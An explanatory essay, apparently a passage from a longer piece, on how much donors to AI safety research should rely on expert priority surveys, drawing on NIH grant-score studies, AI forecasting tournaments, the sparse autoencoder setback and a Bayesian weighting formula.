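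The index can't guide donations directly, since it grades companies' conduct, not what more money would achieve. But a group of donors could use the same design for nonprofits. Each organisation would submit its budget, its recent work and a plan for spending another $200,000, and reviewers with no ties to any of the organisations would judge the plans. Publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously would let donors see how much the reviewers disagree, which the index doesn't show.

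## How much a rating should move a donor

A donor would like to know how useful research areas turn out to be when AI safety researchers rate them 4.5 out of 5, but nobody appears to have checked. The best evidence comes from medicine, because a large government funder has kept its reviewers' scores for decades.

### What review scores predict in medicine

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has committees of scientists score grant applications, then converts the scores to percentiles from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). In 2015, two economists compared these percentiles with the results of 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. It also went with 22% fewer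 papers in the most-cited 0.1%, so the committees had some ability to identify rare successes. Accounting for applicants' records reduced the difference in citations only from about 20% to 15%, which suggests that reviewers weren't just favouring well-known applicants.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, re-analysed the same data and reached a more negative conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variance in citations. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants, chosen by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

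The two results are compatible. The average grant in the full dataset received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. An effect of 15% is about 44 citations, so it explains roughly (44 / 574)², or 0.6%, of the variance. A funder who makes hundreds of grants gains from following the scores, because the luck averages out and the 15% remains, but the result of a donor's single grant will depend mostly on luck.

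Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones over the full range of scores. They found that grants with scores of 2 or better received more citations than the rest, but that differences between scores from 3 to 20 had almost no predictive value. They therefore suggest that the NIH might identify the best 20% of applications and choose among them at random. *Research Funding*, which argues for such a lottery, cites two earlier NIH studies, of more than 400 and of 1,492 applications, in which scores also predicted productivity poorly.

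Surveys of AI safety researchers could do better or worse than NIH reviewers. NIH reviewers read a detailed application and discuss it, while respondents to the IAPS survey read a short description of each area and rated it within a minute or two. But research areas may differ in usefulness more than good applications do, which would make them easier to rank.

Citations are also a poor measure of how much work reduces risk. A paper in a field of 500 researchers can collect more citations than an equally good paper in a field of ten, because more people could cite it. A private report that leads a company to fix a dangerous flaw may get none. Reviewers and the scientists who cite papers tend to share tastes, so work on a fashionable topic can receive good scores and many citations without doing much good. The economists would have preferred to link grants to health and survival, but found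 this too difficult. They also compared funded grants only with each other, so their results can show how well a project went but not what the money added.

### How well experts have predicted AI progress

Forecasts are easier to check than ratings of usefulness. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

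A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so the experts' forecast for 2026 was about two problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four previous best models had solved one each. A gap of three problems on one test would not be much evidence by itself, but experts had also been surprised by AI progress before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives results from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that AI went on to make on four benchmarks, and superforecasters had given it 9.7%. These aren't four separate failures, because events with a probability of 25% happen a quarter of the time and the four benchmarks probably rose for the same reasons, but all the surprises were in the direction of faster progress.

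In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Averaging works because one person's overestimate cancels out another's underestimate. It can't correct an error that most people share, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve. A survey of research priorities may contain the same error, since a respondent who expects slow progress will be more patient with research that takes ten years.

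### A setback in a highly rated field

AE Studio's respondents put interpretability joint first in 2024. Much of the field was then working on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these features helped detect harmful requests to a model, including requests disguised with tricks that weren't in the detector's training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, was almost perfect. A detector that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels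 and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods did as well as these features. Two people worked on both projects, so the results aren't fully independent.

The Google DeepMind team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* went further, describing a move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems where researchers can measure their progress. Neel Nanda, a team member and one of the field's founders, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead. By then the field had grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years.

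The 2024 respondents rated interpretability as a whole, so the failure of one method would not necessarily mean they were wrong. A field can be promising because it has several methods, any of which may fail. Smith and colleagues still consider it crucial to interpret the concepts inside models, and they expect some uses for sparse autoencoders. They were also deciding how to spend their own time, not whether an outside project deserves a grant.

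The negative result was useful because it showed that linear probes could monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute, and it may have saved other teams years of work. It could even support the IAPS survey's high rating for validating interpretability methods, since that is roughly what the team was doing.

Bayes' rule shows how little the setback should change a donor's mind. Suppose she was 70% confident that interpretability deserved its high rating. She thinks a leading method would disappoint with a probability of 60% if the rating was right and 80% if it was wrong. After the bad news, her confidence should be

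(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.64

It falls by only six points, because promising fields also produce many failed methods. The news should matter more to a donor who supported the field specifically in the hope of fully understanding what models are thinking.

### A formula for the weight of a survey

A mean rating combines an area's true usefulness with two kinds of error. Some errors belong to individual respondents and shrink as more people answer. Others are common to most respondents, such as enthusiasm for a fashionable topic, and don't shrink. If "true usefulness" means the rating that fully informed people would give on the same scale, a donor can weight the survey like this:

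weight = T² / (T² + B² + R² / n)

new estimate = prior + weight × (survey mean − prior)

T is the standard deviation of true usefulness across areas, B is the standard deviation of the shared bias, R is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and n is the number of respondents. The prior is the rating the donor expected before she saw the survey. The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to true usefulness and that the shared bias is as likely to be positive as negative. If she thinks specialists generally rate their own field too highly, she should lower the survey mean first.

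Suppose T and B are both 0.5 and R is 1. With four respondents, the weight is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 0.33. For an area with a mean rating of 4.5 and a prior of 3.5, the results are:

| Respondents | Weight of the survey | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 3.94 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 3.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 4.00 |

The donor should never move more than halfway from her prior to the survey's mean, however many people answer. Reducing the shared bias helps more than adding respondents. A survey of 16 people would give a weight of 0.67 and an estimate of 4.17 if B were 0.25.

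The weights can also change the order of two areas. A rating of 4.3 from 16 people gives an estimate of 3.86, slightly above the 3.83 for a rating of 4.5 from four people.

The values of T, B and R are assumptions, but they can be partly checked against the IAPS results. The mean importance ratings of the 76 ranked areas have a variance of about 0.44. If R is 1, individual errors account for about 0.19 of this, given how many people rated each area. That leaves 0.25 for true differences and shared bias combined, half of what the example assumes. If the two are equal, four respondents get a weight of only 0.25. O'Brien and colleagues list variances between about 0.2 and 3 for individual questions, so R is uncertain and probably differs a lot between areas.

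Donors can't tell from the ratings how much of the remaining variance reflects usefulness and how much reflects bias, such as a preference for fashionable areas. Only later results could separate the two. If nearly all of the variance is bias, the survey deserves almost no weight, even with hundreds of respondents.

The NIH studies suggest that 0.33 may be too high. Under the formula's assumptions, the weight equals the share of the variance in true usefulness that the survey accounts for. If a survey predicted usefulness only as well as review scores predict citations among good NIH applications, its weight would be about 0.01, and the donor's estimate would rise from 3.5 to 3.51. That weight is probably too low, because much of the variation in citations is luck that no reviewer could foresee, and good applications are hard to tell apart. But nobody has shown that any survey of AI safety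 researchers should get a weight of 0.33.

### What a donor can use a survey for

Surveys are most useful for finding candidates. A donor who wrongly shortlists an area loses a few hours of reading, so she needs only a broad list of areas and ratings that roughly separate the strong from the weak. She should probably shortlist 20 areas instead of three and add some that too few people rated.

Arb Research's review can help with the next step, because it lists funders, researchers to talk to and published criticisms for many agendas. Its compilers aren't specialists and spent only about two hours on each entry. They acknowledge that they mostly capture work that people can already write papers about. The IAPS survey took its list of areas largely from published research, so a donor who relies on both sources could easily miss early-stage work.

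A donor can also use a survey to question her own ranking. If she writes down her ratings before she looks at the results, she can then investigate the largest gaps. For this she needs the respondents' reasons, which may show that they know something she doesn't or that they value different things. One IAPS respondent worried that forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might help people build more dangerous AI and so cancel out its benefit to safety. That is a reason to be more careful than the area's score suggests. Of the 31 respondents who favoured research on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for top talent, which is a reason to think that money in particular would help.

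A donor needs much more than ratings to set the size of a grant. She has to know how much good each project would do, how quickly the benefit of extra money falls, and what other funders will give. A rating of 4.5 doesn't show that an area should get more money than one rated 4, let alone how much more. If she has $1 million and the best project can use only $150,000, most of her money should go elsewhere, however highly researchers rate that project.

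A donor without expertise has reason to rely on surveys more, because she has little else to go on. Her own impressions may come from whichever charity has the best website. She should set T to her own uncertainty about an area, and if that is 1 instead of 0.5, even four respondents get a weight of 0.67. A donor who has studied the area, and whose uncertainty is only 0.25, should give the same four people a weight of 0.11. Asking one knowledgeable friend is usually no substitute for a survey, since the friend may share the field's biases and adds errors of their own. But the friend can look at a particular project and answer questions about it.

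There are also good reasons to rely on surveys less, since everyone can read a published ranking and other donors may already have acted on it. If ten donors each give $500,000 to an area that can use $2 million, the other $3 million does little good. Detecting latent capabilities, the area with the best-supported high score in the IAPS survey, had already attracted a large funder. O'Brien and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had $40 million to spend and was inviting proposals in 21 areas, including testing whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. But they also point out that companies may want to understate what their models can do, so the area could still be short of money. A donor would have to find out how its funding has changed since.

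A donor who knows little about the field and can't delegate can reasonably use a survey to decide where to look first. If she can give through a grantmaker whose judgement she trusts and who investigates individual projects, that is probably better than picking the top-ranked area, because the grantmaker can find out about each project's team, budget and other funders.

### A survey that would serve donors better

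An organiser who wanted to help donors could start with about 15 projects that need money. The leaders of each project would state its funding gap, what they would do with the next $100,000 and the $400,000 after that, and which other funders they had approached. If 60 respondents each judged five projects chosen at random, each project would receive about 20 judgements.

The organiser would publish the list of people from which the sample was drawn, or at least their employers and specialities, so that donors could see who was missing. Respondents would declare any conflicts of interest. Each would divide a fixed sum, such as $1 million, among their five projects. They could fund only the first stage of a project if they thought the next stage was less valuable than another project. They would also give brief reasons, which the organiser would publish with the results.

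Respondents should also make predictions that someone can check. The IAPS survey partly did this by asking which indicators would best measure progress in each area. In 2024, an organiser could have asked for the probability that a detector built on sparse autoencoders would match a linear probe at spotting disguised harmful requests. A common way to score such answers is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. The detector did not match the probe in DeepMind's experiment, so an answer of 70% would have scored 0.49 and an answer of 30% would have scored 0.09.

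The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel already works somewhat like this, though it forecasts AI progress and doesn't judge projects. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR's measurements can show whether the forecast was right.

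The panel's experience also shows why organisers should publish the exact wording of each question with its result. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. It first reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of rapid progress, and corrected this after readers objected.

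Good short-term forecasters aren't necessarily right about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, only 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on those questions and their views on existential risk. Predictions would be more useful to donors if they were about the projects themselves, such as how likely an AI company is to adopt a team's safety test by the end of 2028 with and without the grant.

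Each project either gets the money or doesn't, so only one of those two predictions can be tested. A lottery like the one proposed for the NIH would help. Suppose funders find 40 projects about equally good and choose 20 at random to fund. If companies adopt the work of 12 funded projects and five unfunded ones, the grants raised the adoption rate by an estimated 35 percentage points. The margin of error would be about 29 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large. Finding out whether grants to higher-rated projects achieve more would take many more projects, so several funders would probably have to pool theirs.

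The organiser should repeat the survey every year or two with many of the same people. Donors could then tell whether opinions had changed or only the mix of respondents, and the ratings would reflect recent funding and research. After several rounds, the organiser could compare the early ratings with what the projects achieved and estimate the shared bias, B, which donors now have to guess.
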